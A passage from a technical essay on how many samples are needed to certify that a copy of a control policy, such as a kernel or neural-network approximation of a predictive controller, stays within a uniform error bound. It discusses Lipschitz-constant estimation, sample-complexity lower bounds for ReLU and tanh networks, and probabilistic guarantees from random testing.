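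Kernel methods limit the complexity of the whole function with a single number. A kernel is a function of two states that equals 1 when they coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. Weighted sums of kernels centred at different states, and the limits of such sums, form a space of functions, and each function in it has a norm, roughly a measure of how much it varies. Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, start from a classical bound. If the policy is in this space and its norm is at most Γ, then

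‖π̂(s) − π(s)‖ ≤ P(s)·√(Γ² − ‖π̂‖²),

where ‖π̂‖ under the root is the norm of the copy, the simplest function in the space that fits the samples. P is zero at the samples and depends only on where they are. The root is the part of the allowance that the data have not yet used, and only this part can hide between the samples.

For example, the common squared-exponential kernel is exp(−r²) at a distance r. If the samples are at the corners of squares with sides of 0.1, P should be largest at the centre of a square, where it is 0.005. With a Γ of 8, the error would be at most 0.04, and 121 samples would be enough for the tank if its policy were in this kernel's space. The bound does not apply to the tank's policy, because the space contains no polynomial other than zero. The space of the Matérn kernel that Tokmak and colleagues use in their experiments contains the tank's formula, but not a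 policy with a crease.

Adaptive spacing places many samples where the policy bends and few where it is flat. It cannot help under a single limit L for the whole square, because functions with limited steepness form one of the convex, symmetric classes for which adaptive queries do not lower the guaranteed uniform error. To help, it needs separate information about each region. ALKIA-X, the algorithm of Tokmak and colleagues, estimates this information. It samples a region on two coarse grids, extrapolates from them to a norm for that region, and calculates how many samples the region needs. If the number is too large, it splits the region and starts again on the parts.

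As a result, ALKIA-X needs very few samples in a region that looks flat, although flat data are the hardest case under a limit on L alone. This reduction relies on the assumption that a region that looks flat on 81 samples is flat. A bump that falls between the points of the coarse grids would not affect the estimate. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that finite samples cannot in general bound the norm of an unknown function, and that their extrapolation may sometimes fail.

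### The cost of proving that the error is small

Suppose the copy is finished and the observer only wants to check it. Each query of the original gives one value of the error e(s) = ‖π̂(s) − π(s)‖, which changes by at most Λ = L + L̂ per unit of distance. The task is to find the maximum of e and to prove that nothing much larger exists. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, determine how many evaluations this takes for an accuracy of ε. Up to a logarithmic factor and factors that depend on the dimension and on how far Λ exceeds the true steepness of e, the answer is

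Λ^d · ∫ ds / (e_max − e(s) + ε)^d,

where the integral runs over the state space and e_max is the largest error.

The procedure that achieves this divides the state space into cells and evaluates e at one point in each. A cell's ceiling is that value plus the most that e could rise within the cell. The procedure repeatedly splits the cell with the highest ceiling and stops once that ceiling is within ε of the largest error found. Cells where the error is far below the maximum have low ceilings, so the procedure stops splitting them early. It has to split cells where the error is close to the maximum until they are about ε/Λ wide.

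A good copy therefore takes the most samples to certify. For the single-input controller with ε = 0.04, the integral is ½·ln(51), or about 2, if the error falls evenly from 2 at one end to 0 at the other, and 1/0.04 = 25 if the error is zero everywhere. In the second case, the observer cannot rule out any region early, because a bump could be anywhere. Bachoc and colleagues point out that one query is enough to find a maximum of a constant function, but proving that it is the maximum takes about (Λ/ε)^d queries.

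Proving that a copy meets the bound ψ takes more queries when its largest error is close to ψ. With ψ = 0.04, the proof for a perfect copy needs to be accurate only to 0.04. If the copy's largest error is 0.03, the proof must be accurate to 0.01, which takes roughly 16 times as many queries when the error is close to 0.03 across most of the square.

The lower limit on the number of queries holds even for a procedure that knows the function exactly, because it would still need those queries to convince anyone who accepts only the limit on steepness and the recorded answers. Exceptions occur only when the assumed limit on steepness is exactly right. For example, a cone with its tip at the centre of a ball takes two evaluations when the assumed limit equals its slope, because the value at the tip gives an upper bound over the ball and a point on the edge attains it.

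### Copying a predictive controller that one owns

These samples are collected mostly by engineers copying their own predictive controllers. They can query any state, and they can design the original controller to tolerate errors up to a uniform bound. Ganguly and Chatterjee argue that a bound that holds only with high probability is too weak for this, because it does not by itself ensure that the controller's optimisation problem still has a solution at the next step.

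Their method, QuIFS, places a smooth bump at every point of a regular grid, scales it by the controller's action there, and adds up the bumps near the current state. This is quasi-interpolation: the sum comes close to the recorded actions but need not match them exactly. The method assumes that each optimisation problem has a unique solution and that the policy has a known L, which the experiments estimate numerically. The stated error bound has three parts:

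- a term C·L·Δ·√D, where Δ is the grid step, D sets the width of the bumps and C is a constant;
- an error that does not vanish as the grid gets finer, but that wider bumps make as small as desired;
- an error from leaving out distant bumps.

The designer chooses D, Δ and the number of neighbouring bumps so that each part is at most a third of the target.

The constant C is too small when only L is known about the policy. C is 1/7 for the type of bump used in most of the examples, and with D = 2 the rule gives a step of 0.0066 for the tank. The centre of a grid square is then 0.0047 from the nearest sample, so flat data allow an error of 0.047, more than the 0.04 that the rule is supposed to guarantee. The steps in the two-state experiments are fine enough to avoid this problem, but the step in the four-state experiment is not. With L = 8 and a step of 0.01, the data allow an error of 0.08,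 while the paper states a guarantee of 0.05.

The table compares these experiments with those of Tokmak and colleagues. The counts for QuIFS follow from the grid step and the size of the state space.

| Controller | State variables | Target error | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuIFS, linear system | 2 | 0.005 | 2 million |
| QuIFS, nonlinear oscillator | 2 | 0.05 | 1 million |
| QuIFS, second nonlinear system | 2 | 0.005 | 330,000 |
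| QuIFS, linear system with disturbances | 4 | 0.05 | 10¹² |
| ALKIA-X, chemical reactor | 2 | 0.0051 | 1.56 million |
| ALKIA-X, plasma device | 3 | none set | 822,000 |

At the reported five seconds per sample, computing a trillion samples would take the paper's 36-core server more than 4,000 years, so sampling the full grid is impractical. The evidence for that controller is a simulated run from one starting state.

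For the reactor, ALKIA-X took 10.3 hours to produce a copy of the controller that computes an action in 44 microseconds. The action ranges from 0 to 2, so the guaranteed error of 0.0051 is about 0.25% of that range. A check at 90,000 evenly spaced states found a largest error of 0.00246, about half the guaranteed bound. An earlier neural copy of the same controller took 500 hours on other hardware, largely because it needed more samples for a statistical check. The ALKIA-X guarantee is deterministic, but it depends on the extrapolated norms being large enough.

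Tokmak and colleagues changed the goal for a system with a third state variable, a plasma device that treats a surface with a jet of ionised gas. Its controller has to fit on a small chip, so they capped the memory for the samples at 75 megabytes and made the copy as accurate as they could within that limit, without fixing an error bound in advance. The copy's largest error on one simulated run was 0.003. It computes an action about 5,000 times as fast as the original, which is the speed the application needed, but it lacks the certificate that the reactor's copy has.

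Ganguly, Gupta and Chatterjee (2025), in *Data-driven learning of feedback maps for explicit robust predictive control*, design the original controller to tolerate the copy's error. They consider linear systems with bounded disturbances and treat this error as one more disturbance. In the tank, an error of 0.04 in the action shifts the next state by up to 0.02, so the designer adds 0.02 to the disturbances that the controller has to withstand. Any copy within 0.04 of this more cautious controller then respects all the constraints. Doubling the allowed error cuts the number of points in a four-dimensional grid by a factor of 16, but the controller has to stay further from its limits.

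Ganguly and Chatterjee had already used this idea for nonlinear systems. The 2025 paper adds a way to solve the worst-case optimisation exactly at each sampled state. There are infinitely many possible disturbance sequences, but the paper shows that a finite number is enough, provided the algorithm finds the worst ones.

The copying step still assumes a known L, and it uses quasi-interpolation with the same constant C for systems with up to five state variables. For larger systems, Ganguly and colleagues use ReLU networks and a theorem that relates a network's size to the uniform error it can achieve. For the tank, with L = 10 and ψ = 0.04, the formula gives about a million layers of 4,374 neurons each. With twelve state variables, the theorem applies only if each layer has at least 500 million neurons. The theorem establishes only that a suitable network exists, and Ganguly and colleagues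 report that training one to meet the bound is difficult in practice.

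## Justifying the smoothness constant

The sample counts for the tank are based on the assumption that L = 10. An observer who doesn't know L might try to estimate it from the samples by dividing the difference between the actions in each pair by the distance between their states, then taking the largest result. This gives only a lower bound on L, which can be much larger, and certification requires an upper bound.

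### A spike that the samples miss

The controller again reads only the liquid level t, with the same ten samples from 0.05 to 0.95. This time its action equals t except between t = 0.78 and t = 0.82. The action climbs from 0.78 to 1.78 as t goes from 0.78 to 0.80, a slope of 50, then drops back to 0.82 at t = 0.82. All ten samples miss this spike, so the slope between every pair of samples is 1.

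The obvious copy is π̂(t) = t. It matches every sample, its own Lipschitz constant is 1, and the fill distance is 0.05.

| | L = 1, from the samples | L = 50, the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Error bound for the copy, (L + 1) × 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.55 |
| Evenly spaced samples that certify ψ = 0.04 for a nearest-sample copy | 13 | 625 |

The copy's actual error reaches 0.98 at t = 0.80, so the bound calculated from the samples is too low by a factor of nearly ten. The bound with L = 50 is correct but far too weak to be useful.

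The envelopes, which are the highest and lowest policies that fit the samples, make the mistake worse. With L = 1, they coincide everywhere between 0.05 and 0.95, so the calculation puts the error there at exactly zero. Huang and colleagues note in their work on Lipschitz interpolation that the steepest sampled slope is the smallest constant consistent with the data. It therefore gives the smallest possible error bound.

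The reasoning is circular, because to trust L = 1 the observer would already have to know that the policy is no steeper between the samples than the slopes computed from them. The same problem arises in the tank. The steepest slope computed from the 100 grid samples is 2.83 whether or not the policy contains the smooth bump, whose slope reaches 46.

### What the estimation results assume

Several theorems show that estimates of L improve with more data. Huang and colleagues study a rule called LACKI, which takes the steepest sampled slope after subtracting an allowance for noise. They prove that its estimate converges to L if the samples eventually fill the state space and the noise has a known maximum size. They also concede that no estimate from finitely many samples is an upper bound on L. When the samples come from a running system, such as the tank as it settles, even convergence can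 fail, because the system may never visit the states where the policy is steep.

Keslin (2026) explains in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that nobody can estimate an upper bound on L without sampling every state, because L is a supremum, the smallest number that no slope anywhere exceeds. Despite the title, the proof concerns a lower confidence bound. The method finds the smallest constant that allows some function to pass close enough to noisy averages at the sampled states, and L is at least that large with a chosen probability. The bound approaches L as samples accumulate if the noise is normally distributed with limited variance, each sampled state has more than three readings, and the states are independent random draws.

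Keslin suggests lowering the confidence level so that the estimate rises and exceeds L more often. This may improve the estimate but doesn't certify it, because random samples can still miss a narrow spike.

A probability of overshooting is available if one knows how common the steep parts are. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, round the steepest sampled slope up to the next value on a fixed list, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With n states drawn uniformly at random (n even), they prove that the result is at least L with a probability of at least

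1 − (1 − Γ)^(n/2).

Here Γ is the chance that the slope between two random states is above the list value just below the correct one. For the spiked controller, the correct value is 64, so Γ is the chance of a slope above 32, which is about 0.0015. Ten samples therefore guarantee only a 0.7% chance of finding the correct value, and guaranteeing a 99% chance takes about 6,200. But these numbers depend on the width and height of the spike, which the observer doesn't know. Malherbe and Vayatis also show that, for any function, random pairs with slopes close to L become rarer as the number of state variables grows.

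Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, work out how many samples a good estimate takes when there is a limit K on the second derivatives, which measure how fast the slope changes. The full statement is in Huang's doctoral thesis, *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (Huang, 2023). On a cube with sides of length M and d state variables, any method that estimates L to within ε for every such function needs at least

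(M·K / (20·ε))^d

exact queries, even if it chooses them adaptively. For K = 10, M = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 25 queries with two state variables and 244 million with twelve. Huang made no attempt to find the best constant in place of 20, so the real requirement may be higher.

One method cuts the cube into small cells, fits a plane to the samples in each, and returns the steepest slope. Its query count grows at the same rate as the lower bound. With normally distributed noise and uniformly random samples, the number of samples needed grows roughly like 1/ε^(d+4) instead of 1/ε^d. With two state variables, halving ε then takes about 64 times as many samples, compared with 4 times as many for exact queries.

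With K known, finite samples do give a valid upper limit on L. Suppose the slope of the level controller changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. The average slope between any two neighbouring samples is 1, so the slope must equal 1 somewhere between them. Every level from 0 to 1 is within 0.15 of such a point, so the slope never exceeds 1 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.5. This assumption rules out the spike. Even with rounded corners, the spike's slope would have to change from 50 to −48 within a distance of 0.04, which requires a K of at least 2,450.

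The observer now has to justify K instead of L, and the samples can't justify K either, because they lie on a straight line and would give an estimate of zero. An observer who has a trustworthy K hardly needs L, because straight-line interpolation between the samples then has an error of at most 10 × 0.1²/8 = 0.0125.

### Safety factors and extreme-value fits

The oldest remedy, which Strongin proposed in 1973, is to multiply the steepest sampled slope by a safety factor. For the spiked controller, a factor of 2 gives L = 2, but the factor would have to be at least 50. Choosing a factor means assuming that the policy is nowhere steeper than that multiple of the steepest sampled slope. Huang and colleagues point out that a principled choice depends on the unknown second derivatives. If a controller does nothing while the tank is close to its resting state, and all the samples come from there,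 the steepest sampled slope is zero and the estimate of L stays at zero whatever the factor.

A more elaborate approach treats the steepest slope as a statistical extreme, like the highest flood in a century. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes the usual procedure, due to Wood and Zhang, for a model of a system's dynamics:

1. Draw a batch of pairs from the data and record the steepest slope among them.
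2. Repeat this many times to get a collection of steepest slopes.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the collection.
4. Use that upper end as the estimate of L.

The fit improves on taking the largest slope in the data because it extrapolates beyond it. But it assumes that the slopes approach L regularly enough for L to be estimated from their pattern. The spiked controller breaks this assumption because every batch from its ten samples has a steepest slope of exactly 1, which leaves no pattern from which to extrapolate to 50.

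Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, reject safety factors as "provably unreliable" and estimate the distribution of slopes instead. They smooth the slopes between all pairs of samples into a density curve and estimate L as the slope at which the curve's right tail falls below a small cut-off. On five test functions of one variable, with at least 100 samples, this overestimated L every time. For a function with a true constant of 8.378, the average estimate from 100 samples was 8.969.

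These results are encouraging for functions that resemble the test functions. But the accompanying theorem shows only that some sampled slope probably comes close to L, not that the final estimate exceeds it. The theorem assumes uniformly random samples, a function with continuous second derivatives, and a sampled region that contains the function's steepest part. The probability it gives also depends on constants that the data do not supply. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) estimates a Lipschitz constant for a probability density by smoothing the samples, finding the steepest slope of the smoothed curve and averaging over several runs. Its upper bound is also asymptotic.

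### Guessed norms in kernel methods

Kernel methods have the same problem with the norm. If every recorded action is zero, the simplest function that fits the data has a norm of zero, however far the policy departs from zero between the samples.

The consequences are clearest in safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a machine by experiment while trying to avoid dangerous settings. It usually relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each setting x a predicted performance μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The guarantee has the form

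|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x),

where f is the true performance and β is the norm of f plus a term for noise. For a fixed kernel, σ depends only on where the samples are, like P in the earlier kernel bound, so β alone has to account for how rough the function is. If the true norm is ten times the guess and noise is negligible, the interval is ten times too narrow.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined how people set β in practice. As far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt (the best-known algorithm) and its variants replaced the proper bound with a rule of thumb, and so lost the safety guarantee. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that guessing too high a norm makes the algorithm overcautious, while guessing too low may lead to unsafe experiments. Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm that performed better than the alternatives on several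 classes of functions. It needs no norm for its safety guarantee, but it does require a known Lipschitz constant.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm instead. The method generates random functions that pass close to the data and uses one of the largest of their norms as the estimate. With 64 random functions, the second-largest norm is high enough with at least 90% probability, at 99% confidence.

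These percentages rest on the assumption that the true function's norm is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. The program builds those functions by summing kernels with random coefficients from a range the user chooses. A larger range tends to produce larger norms, so the estimate partly depends on that choice. The approach worked on simulated robots and a real pendulum, which suggests that the choice can be sensible. But if a policy follows a rule the user doesn't know about, there is no reason to expect its norm to be typical of the generated functions.

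### Where a valid constant can come from

A trustworthy L has to come from knowledge of how the controller works. The simplest case is a mechanical controller such as a float valve, where a lever turns each centimetre of change in the liquid level into a fixed movement of the valve, so the geometry of the lever gives L.

A limit on how fast the valve moves restricts the change in action per second, not per unit of state. If the valve can move by 0.5 per second while the level changes by 0.01 per second, the action can still change by 50 per unit of level, and by more if the level changes more slowly. A rate-limited controller also has to store the valve's last position, so it is no longer a function of the current state alone.

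Designers can also build the limit into a neural network. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) do this in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* for networks that imitate an expert, to make them less sensitive to sensor errors. Each layer can amplify the difference between two inputs by at most some factor, and the product of these factors limits the amplification of the whole network. Training adds a penalty whenever the product exceeds a target. The penalty does not guarantee that the product will end up below the target, but anyone with the trained weights can calculate the product.

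This method controls L̂, the constant of the copy. The error bound also depends on L, the constant of the original, and making the copy smoother gives no information about L. The method helps with L only if the original's designer used it and the observer can verify that they did.

If the limit is too strict, the copy also cannot follow the original. The tank's policy falls from 2 to −2 between opposite corners of the square, which are 1.41 apart. A copy with L̂ = 2 can change by at most 2.83 over that distance, so it is wrong by at least 0.58 at one of the corners. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, though they report little loss of performance in their simulations of walking robots and a balanced pole.

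For a network trained without such a limit, one can calculate the same product from its weights, but the result is often much too high. In the three-neuron bump from earlier, the first layer has a factor of 1 and the second, with weights of 30, −60 and 30, has a factor of 30 + 60 + 30 = 120. The product is therefore 120, but the function's steepest slope is only 30. The product is too high because it adds the three neurons' effects as if they all had the same sign, when they partly cancel. The excess can multiply from layer to layer in deep networks, so if each of eight layers doubles the estimate unnecessarily, the result is 256 times too high.

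The exact constant is harder to compute. A ReLU neuron is either off or passing its input on, and each combination of on and off neurons gives the network one slope. L is the steepest slope among the combinations that actually occur. With two state variables, 50 neurons in a single hidden layer divide the square into at most 1,276 flat pieces, which a program can check one by one. With 50 state variables, there can be 2⁵⁰ pieces, about 10¹⁵. According to Huang's thesis, finding a tight bound is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known method is fast on all large networks.

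Huang describes several compromises between accuracy and computation. Convex optimisation and mixed-integer programming give better estimates than multiplying the layers' constants, but take a lot of computation. A quicker method calculates the network's slope at each point of a grid and takes the largest value. This only samples the slope, so it can miss steeper slopes between the grid points. On the spiked controller's ten sample points, it returns 1.

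An upper bound that is too high is still valid, but it raises the sample count. With twelve state variables, a fourfold excess like the bump's (120 instead of 30) multiplies the count by nearly 17 million.

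## When the policy is known to be a neural network

An observer who cannot read a controller's weights may still know its architecture (the number of layers and neurons) and a limit on the size of the weights. These imply a Lipschitz constant, so the observer can certify a copy with enough samples. Berner and colleagues calculated how many samples this takes, and for all but small networks it is too many to collect in practice.

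### The lower and upper bounds

In this section, L is the number of layers, not the Lipschitz constant, which has no symbol here. A network with L layers computes L rounds of weighted sums with ReLUs between them, so it has L − 1 hidden layers. d is the number of state variables, m is the number of samples, and ε is the uniform error.

Consider all ReLU networks with d inputs, L layers (at least three), up to 3d neurons in each hidden layer, and no weight or bias larger than c in absolute value. If some method recovers every one of these networks to within ε at every state of the unit cube, then

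m ≥ (Ω / (32·d·ε))^d, where Ω = c^L·(3d)^(L−1) / 48.

Ω reflects how steep a bump these networks can make. For ε = 1/1024, the formula becomes

m ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2)).

With three state variables, three layers and weights up to 2, the number of samples is 2³ × 2⁹ × 9³ = 2,985,984, or about 3 million. With fifteen state variables and seven layers, it is about 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, even though the network has only 11,116 weights and biases.

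The number of samples required depends heavily on how the weights are limited. A designer can limit the square root of the sum of squares of all the weights in a layer instead of limiting each weight separately. If that root is at most c, and the same holds for the biases, Ω is only c^L/24. The small example then requires at least 45 samples instead of 3 million, and the large one at least 7 × 10¹⁵ instead of 10¹⁶⁰.

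For the upper bound, Berner and colleagues multiply the constants of the separate layers. With B neurons in each hidden layer and weights up to c, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most c^L·√d·B^(L−1). A copy that returns the action of the nearest sample on a grid therefore achieves a uniform error of ε with at most

(d·c^L·B^(L−1) / ε)^d samples.

Suppose the tank's controller is a network with six neurons in each hidden layer and weights up to 2. For ψ = 0.04, the lower bound and the nearest-sample grid give these numbers:

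| Layers | Minimum for any method | Grid that is enough | Time for the grid at 1,000 queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 52 million | 14 hours |
| 5 | 114,000 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 34 years |
| 7 | 2.4 billion | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 700,000 years |

The owner of the three-layer controller could certify a copy overnight. Certifying a copy of a seven-layer controller would take at least 27 days, and the only method known to be sufficient would take far too long.

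The two bounds grow in the same way with c, L and 1/ε, but when B = 3d they differ by a factor of (1536·d²)^d, which is 2.6 × 10¹² for three state variables. Berner and colleagues suspect that both bounds can be improved.

### Making bumps with small weights

The five-neuron bump from earlier had weights of 20 and 40, which exceed the limit of 2. The proof therefore uses the first two layers to make a low bump and later layers to amplify it. If all six neurons in a layer carry the same value v and every outgoing weight is 2, each neuron in the next layer receives 6 × 2 × v = 12v.

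For the tank, a three-layer network can make a bump of height 24w inside a square of side 2w. With w = 0.05, a bump centered at (0.8, 0.3) is 1.2 high and misses all 100 grid samples. Each additional layer can multiply the height by twelve, up to the limits on the action.

The rest of the proof resembles the earlier coin-toss argument, but uses a single bump and lets the number of queries vary. Take any method that makes 100 queries on average, chosen adaptively or at random. Divide the square into 40 × 40 = 1,600 cells, each with room for a bump 0.3 high. Suppose the real policy is zero everywhere except for one bump, pointing up or down, in one of these cells, which gives 3,200 possible policies.

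1. Run the method on a policy that always returns zero. If it makes at most 200 queries, at least 1,400 cells contain none of them.
2. If the real bump is in one of those cells, every answer is still zero. The method then returns the same copy whether the bump points up or down, so its largest error, averaged over the two cases, is at least 0.3.
3. Averaged over all 3,200 policies, the largest error in such a run is at least 0.3 × 1,400/1,600 = 0.26.
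4. A method that makes 100 queries on average can make more than 200 in at most half of its runs. Over all runs, the average is therefore at least 0.13, so for at least one of the policies the expected error is 0.13 or more.

That is over three times ψ, so 100 samples are not enough even for three layers. The table's minimum of 6 is much lower because the general proof rounds several quantities.

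Also measuring the policy's derivatives at the sampled states doesn't help, because they are zero wherever the bump is absent. More computing power doesn't help either, because the result limits what an observer can learn from the samples even with unlimited computation. Many earlier results instead show that training a network can take an impractical amount of computation.

### Why a small average error needs far fewer samples

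A bump 0.3 high in one of the 1,600 cells changes the average error over the square by less than 0.0002. The full theorem covers a family of error measures indexed by p, where p = 1 is the average error and p = ∞ is the largest error. Its lower bound scales as m^(−1/p − 1/d), where m is the number of samples and d is the number of state variables. With fifteen state variables, halving the bound on the largest error takes 32,768 times as many samples, while halving the bound on the average error takes less than twice as many.

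A counting argument shows that a small average error is achievable, which a low lower bound alone does not prove. If each of the 11,116 weights and biases in the fifteen-input network is a 64-bit number, there are at most 2^711,424 such networks. A candidate network that disagrees with the original on more than 1% of states fits m random samples with probability below 0.99^m. With 50 million samples, the probability that at least one such candidate fits them all is below 1%. So, with 99% confidence, every network of this kind that fits the samples agrees with the original on at least 99% of states. If actions lie between −2 and 2, its average error is at most 0.04.

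Fifty million samples are enough to bound the average error, while guaranteeing a uniform error of 1/1024 takes at least 10¹⁶⁰. The average-error argument doesn't give a uniform bound because a candidate network can be badly wrong in a region that random samples almost never hit. It also doesn't give a practical way to find a network that fits all the samples.

*How many samples are needed to train a deep neural network?* (2024) reports, from theory and experiments, that the average prediction error of ReLU networks falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many samples, and the exponent does not depend on the number of state variables.

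A function that a small network can approximate closely may still need many samples to recover. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) studies functions of d variables that networks with n weights can approximate to within n^(−α) at every point. If n samples were enough to find the n weights, the error would also fall like n^(−α) in the number of samples. The paper proves that, for error measured in the L^p norm, the exponent cannot exceed 1/p + 1/d, however large α is. For the uniform error, where p = ∞, this limit is 1/d. With twelve state variables, halving the guaranteed error therefore takes at least about 4,000 times as many samples, even if doubling the size of the network would reduce the approximation error a thousandfold.

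*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) had already shown that if the number of layers is unlimited, the guaranteed uniform error need not fall like any power of the number of samples. These results describe only the long-run rate, whereas the theorem of Berner and colleagues gives actual sample counts.

### Why polynomials are easier

If the observer knows that the tank's policy has the form a₀ + a₁s₁ + a₂s₂, samples at three states that do not lie on one line determine the coefficients, and the copy is then exact at every state. A polynomial of degree 3 in twelve variables has 455 coefficients, so 455 well-placed samples determine it.

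The difference between two polynomials of degree 3 or less is another such polynomial. If it is zero at all 455 well-placed states, it is zero everywhere, so the two polynomials cannot differ by a bump between the samples. Two neural networks can differ in this way, because a network's weights also determine where its bumps are, and a small change in the weights can move a bump to any gap in the samples.

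The policy only has to be close to a polynomial. *Sampling projections in the uniform norm* (Krieg, Pozharska and colleagues, 2024) considers any family of functions built by adding n fixed functions with adjustable coefficients. It proves that a least-squares fit to 2n suitable samples has a uniform error at most 60√n times that of the best function in the family. For cubic polynomials with 455 coefficients, this means 910 samples and a factor of 1,280. To certify ψ = 0.04, the observer would have to know that some cubic polynomial is within 0.00003 of the policy everywhere.

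The copy can still be a neural network. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) describes networks whose hidden layers have fixed weights that reproduce chosen polynomials, so training adjusts only the last layer. Their error is close to the best possible for the number of samples. But this guarantee assumes that the target is smooth enough for polynomials to approximate it well, and a ReLU network may not be.

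### Students that miss their teachers' spikes

Berner and colleagues also tested how ordinary training performs. They generated "teacher" networks with random weights between −0.5 and 0.5 and trained "student" networks to copy them from samples. All the networks had five layers. The teachers had 32 neurons in each hidden layer, and the students had 32, 512 or 2,048.

The experiment used 40 teachers with one input dimension and 40 with three, and four sample sizes from 100 to 100,000. With three student widths, three batch sizes and three random seeds, this came to 8,640 training runs. The researchers scored each training method by its result on the teacher where it did worst, and reported the best method's score.

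The largest error was clearly higher than the average error throughout. In one dimension, it also seemed to stop falling as samples were added. With 100 samples, the reported student had an average error of 0.00024 and a largest error of 0.0027, about eleven times as high. The plots show that the largest error was high because the teacher had narrow spikes between the samples, which the student missed.

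The same pattern appeared with the wavy function from the first section, log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x), even though it is not a random teacher. The average error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19. All these maxima come from testing at about 17 million random points, so the true maxima could be higher.

The random teachers were nevertheless far easier to copy than the worst case. For one input and 100 samples, the theorem guarantees that some network with the same architecture and weight limit causes an error of at least 0.21. The worst error in the experiment was nearly 80 times smaller. The experiment supports the proof's explanation of how errors arise, but it does not show that typical networks need as many samples as the worst case.

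### Typical networks

Randomly generated networks are usually much less steep than their weights allow. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with random weights of the kind often used to start training. For wide networks without biases, the Lipschitz constant is very likely to be within a constant factor of √(d·(1 + ln H)), where H is the number of hidden layers. Going from one hidden layer to ten raises this expression by a factor of only 1.8. An estimate that multiplies the layers' separate Lipschitz constants would rise by a factor of more than 10,000, because each added layer multiplies it by about 2.8.

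A ReLU network without biases cannot contain an isolated bump, because its output is proportional to distance from the origin along every ray. For common distributions of random biases, Dirksen and colleagues prove an upper bound that grows like √d·(√H + √(ln N)), where N is the number of neurons per hidden layer. This bound is still far below the worst case.

These results describe networks before training, and training can make a network steeper. Even when a network isn't steep, a high-dimensional state space can require a very large number of samples. With twelve state variables and a Lipschitz constant of √12, an observer who relies only on that constant needs about 10²³ samples to certify ψ = 0.04.

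The results on learning random networks are about average error. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) proves that low-degree polynomials approximate most wide random networks well on average, so for a fixed depth and target error, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

Depth can make even average accuracy hard to achieve. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) proves that learnability falls exponentially with depth for random networks in which each neuron outputs only the sign of its weighted sum. In the paper's experiments, standard training methods also did sharply worse on deeper networks.

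### Other kinds of neurons

The theorem of Berner and colleagues applies only to ReLU networks. *Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces* (2023) extends this line of work to networks whose neurons square the positive part of their input. These networks can be even steeper. The paper's bound on their Lipschitz constant raises the limit on the weights to the power 2^L − 1 instead of L.

Networks with tanh neurons, which map any input smoothly to a value between −1 and 1, need a different proof. If a tanh network is exactly zero throughout some region, however small, it is zero everywhere, so it can't produce a bump that is exactly zero elsewhere. *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) avoids this problem by using the rounding of very small numbers to zero on computers.

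Their construction applies tanh repeatedly. If each layer computes tanh(2x), an input of 0.1 becomes 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94 and 0.95 over six layers, while −0.1 becomes −0.95. Further layers bring the values closer to the fixed points at ±0.96. The network first makes a broad bump that is positive in a small cube and negative outside it. Repeated layers turn this bump into a sharp step, and the last layer shifts the lower level to zero. The output outside the cube is then too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

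Grohs and Trödler consider networks with fifteen inputs, twelve layers, 45 neurons per hidden layer and weights up to 2, and assume that the computer rounds anything below 10⁻⁶⁹ to zero. Every method that uses up to 10⁷¹ samples then has a uniform error of at least 0.49 on some such network. The proof does not work for exact arithmetic, but a bump remains possible even when the rounding is extremely fine. With a threshold of 10⁻³⁰⁶, close to the smallest number that standard 64-bit arithmetic represents at full precision, the same error is still possible after 10¹³ samples.

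## Accepting a guarantee for most states instead of all

The sample counts above are so large because the claim covers every state, including narrow regions that tests almost never hit. An observer who can tolerate large errors at a small share of states needs only a few thousand random tests, no matter how many state variables there are or how steep the policy is.

### What a clean set of random tests establishes

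The observer chooses a probability distribution over the states, such as the uniform distribution on the square. A state is bad if the copy's error there exceeds ψ, and p is the probability that a state drawn from this distribution is bad. The observer fixes the copy, draws n states independently from the distribution, and compares the copy with the original at each of them.

1. A single test misses the bad states with probability 1 − p.
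2. All n tests miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn).
3. If p were larger than ln(1/δ)/n, this probability would be below δ.

If no test shows an error above ψ, the observer can therefore say with confidence 1 − δ that p is at most ln(1/δ)/n. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 2.996, so 2,996 tests without such an error give a bound of 0.1%. These tests take about a minute at 20.73 milliseconds per action, the speed of the reactor controller from the first section. A controller with twelve state variables also needs 2,996 tests, compared with the 4.5 × 10³¹ grid points needed for a uniform bound.

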